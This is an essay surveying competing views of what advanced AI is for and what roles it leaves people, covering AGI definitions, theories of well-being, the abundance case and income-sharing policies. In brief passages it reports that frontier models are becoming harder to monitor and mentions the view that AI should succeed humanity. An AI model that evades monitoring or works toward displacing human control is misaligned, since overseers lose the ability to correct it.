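# What advanced AI is for, and what role it leaves for people: the competing positions

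## What it means to ask what advanced AI is for

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, but their leaders disagree about what it should do, and each answer leaves people a different role. Some want it to make goods and medical discoveries cheap. Others want it to strengthen individuals, to help workers at their jobs, or to serve humanity under close control. A few thinkers would welcome AI replacing humanity. Economists, philosophers and the Pope have also joined the argument.

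In *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, Meta's head Mark Zuckerberg accused unnamed others in the industry of wanting superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human performance) to be "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". Meta, he wrote, would instead give each person a superintelligence to direct at their own goals. His accusation combines the complaints that a few institutions would direct the AI, that machines would do the work, and that everyone else would depend on handouts. These don't have to occur together. Voters could control how a fully automated country shares its output, for example, and one company could make all the important decisions even where most people still work.

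It is also hard to find anyone who admits to the view. VentureBeat read the letter as a criticism of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had himself written of giving each person a team of AI experts, which sounds much like Zuckerberg's plan. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) have since written that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. Whether that answers Zuckerberg depends on what "purpose" means.

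### Three senses of purpose

Someone who says what AI is for may be reporting what its makers intend. They may be predicting what it will end up doing, given who pays for it and what competition rewards. Or they may be saying what people ought to use it for, which could differ from both.

Suppose a company's managers buy AI agents as assistants, and the developer intends the agents to help people do more of what they choose. That aim is close to how Altman and Pachocki describe their own systems. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives only its author's own views, considers the managers' incentives instead. If the agents come to do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the manufacturing, and the company does all this better than rivals whose staff work alongside AI, then human involvement only slows the business down. Managers and owners then have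 a strong reason to hand over control. If the same thing happens across the economy, people lose control of commerce without anyone intending it. Whether they should let this happen is a separate question, and the essay allows that people might do very well if the machines held them in high regard, or might become irrelevant to how the world goes.

The argument's weak point is its premise that a human adds only delay. Customers may want a person who answers for mistakes, and the law can require one. Incentives can also change. Daron Acemoglu, an economist who has long argued that societies choose the path a technology takes, proposes in Social Europe to change them through antitrust action, public investment in AI that complements people, and workers' rights over the data these systems depend on. Still, Altman and Pachocki themselves call the incentives of commercial and national competition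 hard to escape.

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 2026, Zuckerberg says he does not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. A developer who expects rivals to build it anyway has a reason to rush, whatever future its staff would prefer. Zuckerberg's charge therefore looks weak as a description of OpenAI's stated intentions but much stronger as a worry about incentives, though that worry applies to Meta too. What companies sell and how their customers use it are better evidence here than any manifesto.

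Claims about what ought to happen are often worded as descriptions. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft AI, writes that technology's purpose is to help advance human civilisation and let everyone live happier, healthier lives. Plenty of existing technology does neither, but he adds that people should reject any technology that fails this test, which makes clear that he is setting a standard.

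### The roles people might keep

"Dole" concerns only one role, the producer, who makes things or provides services that others want, usually for pay. Most arguments about automation are about producers. But a person who stops producing might still be a decision-maker, who chooses ends such as what a company makes, which laws a country passes, or how to spend a Saturday. Altman and Pachocki expect this role to last, and say that deciding what is worth doing will be a key long-term job for people. People can keep this role without outperforming the machine, just as a patient can decide about surgery she could never perform. But if she can't follow the surgeon's reasons, she is mostly just agreeing, and her part in the decision is small.

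People are also discoverers, who find out what nobody knew before. Discovery differs from production because a mathematician may want to understand a theorem as well as have a proof of it. People are also carers and companions, who raise children, sit with the sick and keep their friends company. In these roles, it can matter who does something as well as how well they do it. A daughter's visit has a value that a visit from an equally cheerful stranger lacks. Suleyman wants AI companions to support human connection without replacing it, and Zuckerberg promises an agent that helps people be better friends.

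Finally, people are bearers of value. Their lives matter for their own sake. Philosophers call this final value, as opposed to the instrumental value of things that are useful for what they bring about. A being whose interests count in this way is a moral patient. A newborn is a moral patient despite producing nothing, so a machine cannot take this role from people by being more capable. Whether some machines might come to share the role is a separate question, and it matters a lot to people who would welcome AI as humanity's successor. However, someone could keep this role and lose all the others, which is roughly what "dole" suggests.

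### AGI and superintelligence

The industry usually calls its target artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but no definition is universally accepted. OpenAI's Charter, which dates from 2018 according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work.

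Other definitions are based on cognitive ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". The researchers start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. They select ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, and storing long-term memories. Each ability counts for 10% of a score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for storing new memories. These scores are now old, and the researchers acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. They also warn that a system could score 90% and still have something like amnesia.

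Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework grades systems by how many kinds of task they can do and how well they do them compared with people. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), "Competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that the framework doesn't require real-world use because law, ethics or safety may prevent a capable system from being deployed. DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), still measures systems against human cognition and criticizes existing tests for covering too little of it.

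Two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define AGI differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checks it against five families of definition. The claim holds only under the family based on task performance. It fails under three others, and under the economic family it can't be judged without evidence that machines are replacing labour. This is one author's scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the particular verdicts shouldn't carry much weight, though the general point should.

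A definition can also introduce a purpose when people start to measure success by it. If engineers adopted the Charter's wording as their target, progress would consist of machines outperforming people at jobs. A tool that made nurses better at diagnosis would not count as progress, however many patients it saved, unless it also brought machines closer to outperforming the nurses. A tool that helped parents bring up their own children would not count either, because nobody pays them for it. The Charter itself contains no instruction to replace workers. Its definition concerns what systems can do, and the mission it serves is for AGI to benefit all of humanity.

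Cognitive definitions have a similar problem, because they take the human mind as the thing to match. Acemoglu thinks this is the industry's basic design mistake. People learn from a few examples and by trial and error in the world, while AI models learn from enormous training sets and are good at finding patterns in them. Because the two are so different, he argues, it makes more sense for AI to do what people can't than to imitate them. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues more broadly against making AGI the field's goal.

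Hendrycks and colleagues call what Zuckerberg fears "Replacement AI", meaning AI that performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and so makes human labour economically obsolete. AGI as they define it could arrive without Replacement AI if the systems cost too much to run or could not do physical work. For a related reason, they refuse to define AGI by how much money it makes. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered counting an AI as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit, but the iPhone has earned billions and is not generally intelligent.

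Superintelligence is easier to define, at least in principle. Hendrycks and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, use the word for AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. But usage still shifts. Suleyman and his co-author Michael Bhaskar wrote in 2023 that AGI would beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill; by 2025 Suleyman was describing AGI as the point where AI matches people, and superintelligence as what lies far beyond. Companies have also begun to use names that indicate what the technology is for. Meta's "personal superintelligence" is directed by its individual user. Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" stays limited, controllable and subordinate to people. Suleyman imagines it as a series of systems for particular domains such as medicine, although a system that excels only at medicine isn't a superintelligence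 on the usual definition.

### What makes a life go well

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) hopes that AI will help people achieve their goals, be happier and more fulfilled, and have "an excellent life". These may be different things. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being (what makes a life good for the person living it) into three kinds, a division that comes mainly from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

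Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. In 1974, Robert Nozick tested this view by imagining a machine that gives you any experiences you like while you float in a tank. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Many people say they would not plug in for life, which suggests that they want to do these things as well as feel as if they were doing them. A hedonist can reply that people refuse only because they are attached to the life they already have.

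Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when a person gets what they want. Parfit imagined someone offering to inject you with an addictive drug. It gives no pleasure, but you wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and you have a free supply for life. You now have many strong desires, all satisfied, yet your life seems no better. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only what people would want on informed reflection, or what they want for their life as a whole. An AI product that created a craving and then satisfied it would raise the same problem.

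Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. But it is hard to claim that life is going very well for a woman who has everything on the list and takes no interest in any of it. Defenders can add enjoyment to the list, or say that the other goods count only when a person cares about them.

These theories imply different judgments of the dole Zuckerberg describes. If it were comfortable and pleasant, a hedonist would have little objection to it. A desire theorist would ask whether people wanted to work. A list theorist who counts achievement as a good might object even if every recipient were content. "Flourishing", which Altman also promises, means a life going well as a whole and is usually closer to the list theory.

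Zuckerberg tries not to take a position on what the best life is. He writes that the history of democracy and economics has shown that the question has no single objective answer, so people should decide for themselves. That history shows that people disagree, which doesn't mean there is no answer. But his policy doesn't depend on that premise, because someone can think friendship is good for everyone and still not want Meta or a government to enforce it.

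### Disagreements about facts and about values

Part of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) wrote in September that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He dismisses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, as a trope from the 1960s. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took nearly the opposite view in November. Raj (2026) quotes him in *Superintelligence is arriving* as saying that the gaps left before AI greatly surpasses people in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

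Wang also said that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. That is a value judgment, which no experiment will settle. Newport could agree with it while thinking Wang's forecast absurd, and someone who looked forward to AI succeeding humanity could accept the forecast and reject the judgment. A useful way to tell whether a dispute is about values is to imagine that both sides accept the same predictions and see whether they still disagree. Bad enough employment data would refute Zuckerberg's expectation that AI will bring more employment over time, but he might still believe that individuals should direct AI.

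The most striking evidence of what AI systems could do in late 2026 came from mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, developed with the company's Claude model. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two bodies behind the proof-checking language Lean and its library, certified the formal proof a day later. It runs to about 17 million lines, and the Fields Medal winner James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it. Alpöge had steered the work towards a promising approach, but he wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.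 In computer security, *The Silent Consensus* describes AI systems finding critical vulnerabilities in the internet's core infrastructure that October. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* reports that models have become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, and that in September the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable ones for safety and security work. None of this shows that AI matches skilled people at everything. A program can check every line of a formal proof, but nothing comparable exists for nursing or running a school. Newport wrote before the proof came out, and one theorem doesn't refute him, but it is a reason to be more careful about claiming that these models will never do something.

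### The main positions

The table sets out the positions in the dispute, and many people hold more than one. OpenAI's statements fit at least three rows. The abundance row draws on *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive restates his hope that powerful AI will raise the quality of life for everyone. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that people could live well without paid work. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants controllable AI tools instead of systems that replace people. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks humanity should prepare for AI to succeed it and need not fear this.

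| Position | Purpose of advanced AI | Human role | Good appealed to | Main proponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Make goods, cures and discoveries cheap | Beneficiary, and chooser of what to do with the gains | Health and prosperity | Amodei; Altman |
| Individual empowerment | Help each person invent and pursue their own goals | Decision-maker, discoverer and producer | Freedom and agency | Zuckerberg (Meta); Altman and Pachocki |
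| Complement to skill | Do what people can't, so that they can do more | Producer | Decent work and shared prosperity | Acemoglu (Social Europe) |
| Life after work | Free people from the need to earn | Carer, companion, player of games | Leisure and self-chosen activity | Danaher |
| Service under control | Solve human problems while staying subordinate | Decision-maker | Safety and human self-government | Suleyman; OpenAI; Aguirre |
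| Merger | Extend human minds and bodies | Participant, in altered form | Greater capacities and longer life | Kurzweil |
| Succession | Carry intelligence beyond humanity | Ancestor | The growth of intelligence, whoever has it | Sutton |

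## AI as the means to abundance

The hope that machines will end material want is much older than AI. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He was mostly extending compound growth, since capital that grows by 2% a year multiplies about sevenfold in a century. With that much wealth, he thought, people might work only fifteen hours a week, and mainly to avoid feeling restless.

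Keynes's income forecast has held up very well. Economic historians' estimates imply that income per head is now between four and five times its 1930 level in Britain, and between five and six times in the United States, despite a world war that his forecast assumed would not happen. Working hours, however, remain well above his forecast. German workers have some of the shortest hours in the rich world and still average about 26 a week over the whole year, including holidays. Americans average closer to 35. But Shin (2026), in *Poverty in the age of plenty*, goes too far in writing that more leisure "failed to materialize". Hours per person in rich countries have roughly halved since the late nineteenth century, according to the columnist Stuart Kirk in *أكبر فرصة استثمارية على الإطلاق بدأت للتو* ("The greatest investment opportunity ever has just begun"), although some of that fall came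 before Keynes wrote.

Kirk thinks people keep working because they spend the time they save on things they value more. For instance, when household appliances reduced the hours women spent on housework, many women took paid jobs instead of resting. Keynes predicted the growth correctly but didn't know what people would want to do with it, and today's forecasters could easily make the same mistake.

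The modern case for abundance through AI needs four premises:

1. AI can make goods and discoveries far cheaper than they are now.
2. The lack of these things is a main obstacle to good lives.
3. The gains will reach most people.
4. What people lose with their present roles is worth less than what they gain.

The journalist Kelsey Piper doubts the last premise. In *Humans Were Never in Control*, Hanania quotes her worry that GDP could rise a hundredfold and still leave most people with little to look forward to. The other three premises are mostly about economics and politics.

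The investor Albert Wenger, on his blog Continuations, says that a society reaches sufficiency when it has enough to meet human needs, and abundance only when it can meet wants too. Wants may have no limit, so abundance is much harder to reach. Sufficiency would already be a huge achievement, but showing that AI could help to feed and house everyone only shows that sufficiency is possible, not abundance.

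### Who promises abundance

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that intelligence and energy have long been the basic limits on human progress, and that both will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He expects robots to build more robots and data centres to help build more data centres, so that the price of intelligence falls towards the price of the electricity that runs it. He also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks the world will get richer so quickly that people can consider policies they never could before.

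Altman also wrote of "intelligence too cheap to meter". In *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, Kirgis (2026) writes that such slogans echo earlier technological eras. This one comes from nuclear power. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity too cheap to meter. Nuclear electricity did not turn out to be cheap, even though uranium did, because reactors cost so much to build.

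In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay, Amodei is more careful about what intelligence can do. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He asks how much faster the world would improve with this extra intelligence, much as an economist might ask how much output one more worker adds, and lists what would limit the gains. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, people make laws and resist change, and intelligence can't overcome the limits set by physics.

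He still concludes that AI could speed up biology about tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Small groups of scientists often made these discoveries years after they first became possible, so more talent would find more of them sooner. The results could include prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, an end to most cancer, and lifespans of around 150 years. He is much less sure about economic growth. He describes 20% annual growth in developing countries as a dream scenario, and he doesn't assume that AI will fix inequality or corruption.

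Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, speaks of "radical abundance" and wants AI to solve what he calls root-node problems, where one solution opens up many others. His usual example is nearly free clean energy, which would make turning seawater into drinking water cheap. But he makes the promise conditional on fair distribution, which he and Amodei both call a political rather than technical question, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *탈희소성 사회가 된다면* ("If we become a post-scarcity society").

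Elon Musk goes further, predicting at an investment forum in November 2025 that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years, much as growing vegetables is optional when shops sell them. He expects robots to produce so much that everyone has a "universal high income", rather than the modest sum people usually mean by a basic income. But high output alone wouldn't make that income universal, because people with no job and no robots would still need a payment from the government or a share in the robots.

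The start-up Mechanize is unusual because its founders openly want to automate all work. Their economic argument starts from a standard formula for output, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where K is capital such as machines, L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is capital's share. If α is one third, doubling the machines raises output by only about 26%, because there are no extra workers to use them. But if AI can do the work, a company can build labour just as it builds machines. Doubling both doubles output, and the owners can reinvest the extra in more of both. Before starting the company, two of the founders, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, reviewed this argument in a 2023 paper. They concluded that growth about ten times faster than today's is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in this was unwarranted.

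Mechanize's founders also argue, in *The future of AI is already written* (2025), that full automation will come whatever anyone prefers, because inventors often reach the same discovery independently and societies that refuse a powerful technology tend to lose out to those that adopt it. So they think the real choice is whether to speed it up, and they want to. But inevitability wouldn't make full automation good, so they still need the abundance argument. If full automation is coming anyway, speeding it up brings cures to people who would otherwise have died waiting, but it also leaves governments less time to decide who gets the income.

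### OpenAI's note against full automation

In a note of 8 June 2026, Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that OpenAI does not want to automate everything, which seems to reject Mechanize's goal only in part. They rule out a world where AI does everything, including choosing the goals, but a world where it does nearly all of today's paid work would be compatible with what they wrote. OpenAI's three goals are to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy, and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Altman and Pachocki think that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, so they plan to automate much of their own profession first.

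The note does change the position in one important way. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman mostly treats lost jobs as a cost that a richer world can afford to deal with. He and Pachocki now call complete automation "unfulfilling", which concedes that people could lose something that more goods would not replace. They also put more weight on what people do with the technology. Their model is rural electrification in the 1920s, when light at night mattered less as a novelty than for what families did with the longer day. (They put the rise in average real income by the end of the century at about 50%, which undersells their own case, since American income per head more than quadrupled.)

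Altman and Pachocki promise less than Musk does about sharing the gains. They write that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share", which does not guarantee anyone a share. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported that their note appeared on the day OpenAI confidentially filed to go public, and suggested that this made it read more like public relations. The timing alone doesn't show that Altman and Pachocki were insincere.

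### What cheap intelligence makes cheap

Intelligence is getting cheaper. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, announced that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Luna, now cost 80% less, at $0.20 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. A larger model in the same family had helped engineers cut the cost of serving OpenAI's models by 20%. Friar defines abundance as intelligence that keeps getting more capable, more affordable and more valuable to its users. By that definition, abundance has arguably begun, but the broader argument holds only if cheap intelligence also makes houses, medicines and food cheap.

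Suppose AI can't reduce a share s of a product's cost but makes the rest k times cheaper. The new cost is s + (1 − s)/k of the old one, which never falls below s however large k becomes. If land is 30% of the cost of a house, then free design, materials and robot builders still leave 30% of the price. The house becomes a bit over three times cheaper, which is a great improvement but isn't abundance. The saving could also be smaller, because richer buyers would bid up the price of land. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a similar point about whole economies in 2017, arguing that growth may depend less on what we do well than on essential things that are hard to improve.

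Some of these bottlenecks are legal. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) says that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval system. If scientists now need four years to find a candidate, an AI that found one instantly would shorten a twelve-year wait only to about eight. After that first delay, new treatments could arrive much faster because many more drugs would be going through approval at once, but only if regulators could handle the volume. Amodei fears that without reform AI will "simply jam or overload this system". He wants agencies to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity and dosage in place of some experiments, and for comparing treated patients with simulated control groups.

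His broader reply to the bottleneck objection, from *Machines of Loving Grace*, is that intelligence gets around obstacles given time. Researchers can invent experiments that need fewer animals, or persuade a government to change a rule. This is plausible for drug approval because more effective drugs need smaller trials. It is less plausible for housing, where AI can draft a planning application but neighbours can still object. Politicians and activists in America's separate "abundance" movement, who campaign for more housing and energy, have worked mainly on permits. Breakthrough Journal's *Abundance Between 2026 and 2028* (2026) counts hundreds of state permitting bills in two years. That is encouraging, but permitting has taken this much legislation even though people could understand the problem without superintelligence.

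Another bottleneck may lie in the AI systems themselves. Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, finds the broader economy "almost remarkably unchanged" despite exponential gains in what AI agents can do. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) explain this by distinguishing competence (skill at individual tasks such as coding) from coordination (the ability of agents to work together). Companies need both, but most benchmarks measure only competence. On this account, the economy could change suddenly once coordination improves. The theory is reasonable, but someone who holds it could keep expecting a transformation however long the economy stays the same, so it would help to have a measure of coordination that could prove the theory wrong.

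Even where AI reduces costs, sellers don't have to lower prices. Suleyman promised in late 2026 that the average person would live like "a Western millionaire in a decade". Novaknown's *Microsoft's AI Chief Promises Abundance as Microsoft 365 Prices Rise* (2026) points out that in July Microsoft had raised its cheapest office plan for frontline workers from $2.25 to $3 a month, citing an AI assistant among the reasons. Novaknown also says that data centres have added $29.4 billion to power bills in the mid-Atlantic states. One software price is weak evidence about the next ten years. The power bills are more worrying because they show AI competing with households for scarce electricity. Amodei thinks AI companies should pay for such increases, and says Anthropic has pledged to.

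### Whether plenty makes lives better

The claim that a lack of goods stands in the way of a good life is obviously true for very poor people, and the World Bank counts around 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day. A lack of discoveries stands in the way for nearly everyone, since even a billionaire can't buy a cure for Alzheimer's disease before someone finds one.

But people can lack things that the world already has in plenty. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that in several famines, including the one in Bengal in 1943, people starved because they could no longer afford food, not because the total supply had collapsed. A wage would have helped them more than a machine that grew more rice.

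It is less clear that more goods would help in rich countries. Brink Lindsey, a policy scholar who previewed his book on the subject in the Niskanen Center's *Abundance of what abundance for what*, argues that these countries have largely solved Keynes's economic problem but their people are miserable anyway. He points to obesity, phone addiction, drug overdoses, falling test scores and fewer marriages. Strain (2026), in *Does the struggle for subsistence precede the struggle to live well?*, replies that American life expectancy is rising again and is higher than in the 1990s, and that much poorer societies, such as the United States in the years before its civil war, have been in far worse shape. Strain is right that wealth hasn't ruined society, but Lindsey could still be right that doubling it again would do little for most people who already live comfortably. If so, the abundance argument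 is much stronger for medicine and for poor countries than for consumer goods in rich countries.

Some things can't become abundant. Keynes distinguished the needs we have regardless of other people from the needs whose satisfaction makes us feel superior to them, and thought the second kind might be insatiable. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), Fred Hirsch called goods of this competitive kind positional goods, whose value to a person depends on how much of them other people have. If the most prestigious university doubled its intake, for example, it would teach more students but confer less prestige on each. Houses with a sea view on the quietest street are also positional goods, because their number is limited.

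This is a problem for Suleyman's promise. Part of what millionaires enjoy today depends on having more money than other people, which lets them live on better streets and pay for other people's time. Even if AI could give everyone a millionaire's medical care, they couldn't all live in the most desirable places. As other goods get cheaper, people may spend more of their income competing for positional ones. Kirk reports that food and clothing's share of British household spending has halved since 1957, and he expects future demand to come from wants such as belonging, recognition and status.

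A defender of abundance can reply that the aim was never to supply positional goods. Curing a child's leukaemia is just as valuable when other children recover too. People can also compete in many different groups, so someone with an ordinary job can be the best chess player in town, and cheap goods might give them more time to play. The reply works well for health and food but less well for housing, because people who need somewhere to live also have to outbid others for the location.

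Abundance can also make other things scarce. Suleyman himself introduced his essay of 18 November 2026, *The challenges of more and less*, by warning that every form of abundance creates new problems and new scarcities. The economist Herbert Simon gave the classic explanation in 1971. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so a wealth of information makes attention scarce. Understanding may become scarce in the same way if more proofs turn out like that of the Riemann hypothesis. In the issue of The Humanist Review (2026) that carried Suleyman's essay, the investor Garry Tan writes that as software becomes easier to build, the scarce skill is knowing what should exist. AI will probably filter information and explain proofs, but people will then have to know which explanations to trust.

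### Who would receive the gains

Some historical evidence supports the claim that most people would benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, because competitors copied the innovations and prices fell. The rest went mostly to consumers. Tyler Cowen, another contributor to The Humanist Review, adds that free time and better services can make people wealthier without showing up in GDP.

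These gains depended on competition, though. Aghion warns in the same issue that a new technology can either let innovators in or entrench dominant companies. The gains also depended on consumers having money, which for most people meant wages. If AI greatly reduced the demand for human work, low prices would do little for people with no income. Amodei fears an economy stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", where growth comes easily but is hard to share with everyone. He would start with measures that keep people employed, such as tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which compensates workers who have to take lower-paid jobs. If job losses turned out to be large and permanent, he would move to long-term income support.

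A universal basic income gives each person cash to spend on anything for sale. Amodei suggests paying for it with taxes on the relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost roughly $3 trillion a year, about a tenth of the country's present output. That is a lot to raise now, but it would be much easier after a few years of the growth Amodei expects. In an experiment that Altman helped to fund, researchers gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group who got $50 a month. However, they hadn't lost their jobs to machines, so the experiment is little guide to how people would live on such a payment permanently.

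Universal capital accounts, which Amodei also mentions, would give each person investments. If income shifts from workers to the owners of machines, the accounts would grow, and their holders would have something to sell or pass on. But at a return of 4%, it takes $500,000 to produce $20,000 a year, and giving every American adult a $500,000 account would require most of the wealth American households now own. So the accounts could replace wages only if they started long before people needed them, or if AI first made the stock of capital much bigger. People could also sell too early or invest badly.

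A public wealth fund avoids that risk by holding the assets for everyone and paying a dividend. OpenAI included such a fund in its policy proposals of April 2026, and Senator Bernie Sanders also wants one, according to *L'IA nous mène-t-elle à une prospérité sans précédent ou une ruine absolue ?* (Gaven and Solignac, 2026). But the security of the dividend depends on politics. Alaska has paid its residents from an oil fund since 1982, and the payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025 as legislators and governors argued over the budget.

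In 2024 Altman suggested what he called universal basic compute. Each person would get a share of the computing power that runs an advanced model, which they could use, sell or donate to something like cancer research. This would give people a means of production as well as something to spend, and it would guarantee access even if companies preferred to reserve their best models for large customers. But if the share were a fixed number of tokens, Friar's 80% price cut would have reduced its market value by 80% in a day. A fixed percentage of all computing power would hold its value better. People with no good use for the compute would sell it to pay the rent, so for them the scheme would be a basic income of unpredictable size.

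Jacobs and Imas (2026), economists at Google DeepMind, rate eleven such policies in *Economic Policy for AGI* on welfare, how much agency they give people, feasibility, and whether they would hold up across different futures. A DeepMind paper with the same title covers 24 policies and favours a negative income tax as the central policy. This tax pays the most to people who earn nothing and gradually less as they earn more, so it costs less than paying everyone and can expand automatically if wages fall. The researchers used a team of AI agents to evaluate the policies, so the ranking partly reflects the models' weighting of the options.

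A Kyunghyang Shinmun columnist thinks that the tools for sharing the gains mostly exist already, and that the obstacle is getting concessions from the people who now hold capital and power. That seems right within a rich country. Sharing the gains between countries is harder, because most people live outside the United States and can't vote for a tax on American companies. Altman and Pachocki want to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI, but access to a model isn't an income. In 2020 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became a substantial share of the world's output. Companies give up little by promising this while such profits look unlikely, so the clause would have to bind them before they get rich.

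## AI as a tool in each person's hands

In *The Future is for Everyone* (Meta, 10 August 2026), Mark Zuckerberg argues that every person should have a superintelligent agent and tell it what to do. He worries less about how the things AI produces are shared than about a few people deciding what AI does, which might happen even if everyone got a fair share.

Zuckerberg argues that no technology can satisfy everyone, because people value different things. A single superintelligence would therefore have to put some people's values ahead of others', and could not be benevolent to everyone. A small group of experts in charge of it would have the same problem. He concludes that each person should direct their own AI agents. These agents will often work against each other because their users want different things, and he expects this rivalry to keep people safe, much as competing interests restrain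 each other in a democracy.

He sums up his philosophy in three claims: individual empowerment is the source of prosperity, invention is the main purpose of superintelligence, and a balance of power is the foundation of safety. The safety claim matters most, because if it is false, giving people superintelligence could be disastrous however inventive they became.

### Disagreement as a reason to disperse power

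Value pluralism is the view that many different things are good and that no single ranking of them is correct. Isaiah Berlin, its best-known defender, argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that goods such as liberty and equality can conflict, and that choosing between them means losing something valuable. If one sister gives up her career to care for a parent and another keeps hers, neither has necessarily made a mistake. If Berlin is right, an AI that chose one way of life for everyone would destroy something valuable even if it chose well.

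This is a good argument against an AI that tells people how to live, but a single AI could do much less. A water company supplies monks and nightclub owners without judging how they live. A single superintelligence might cure diseases and watch for pandemics while leaving other choices to individuals. It would still have to favour some values, such as when deciding how much privacy to give up for safety. But democratic governments also make such decisions, and Zuckerberg takes them as his model.

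Putting AI in each person's hands also favours some values over others. Suppose a mother wants her children to grow up in a town where pupils learn from teachers and each other, without AI tutors. She can't get this by instructing her AI agent, because it depends on what other families do. People have to decide some things together, and Zuckerberg offers little guidance on how they should do so.

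Zuckerberg gives another reason for dispersal, which is that trusting an absolute power to look after people has gone badly in the past. Even if everyone agreed about the good life, they would have reason not to rely on one company to provide it. This is probably his better argument. The Week's *Meta*, a round-up of reactions, quotes the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee as saying that Meta lacks an all-powerful closed model only because it failed to build a competitive one. That might explain why Zuckerberg makes the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. In the same round-up, Adam Thierer, writing for National Review, welcomes Zuckerberg's optimism and denies that all AI is dangerous enough to keep closed.

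### Prosperity and invention

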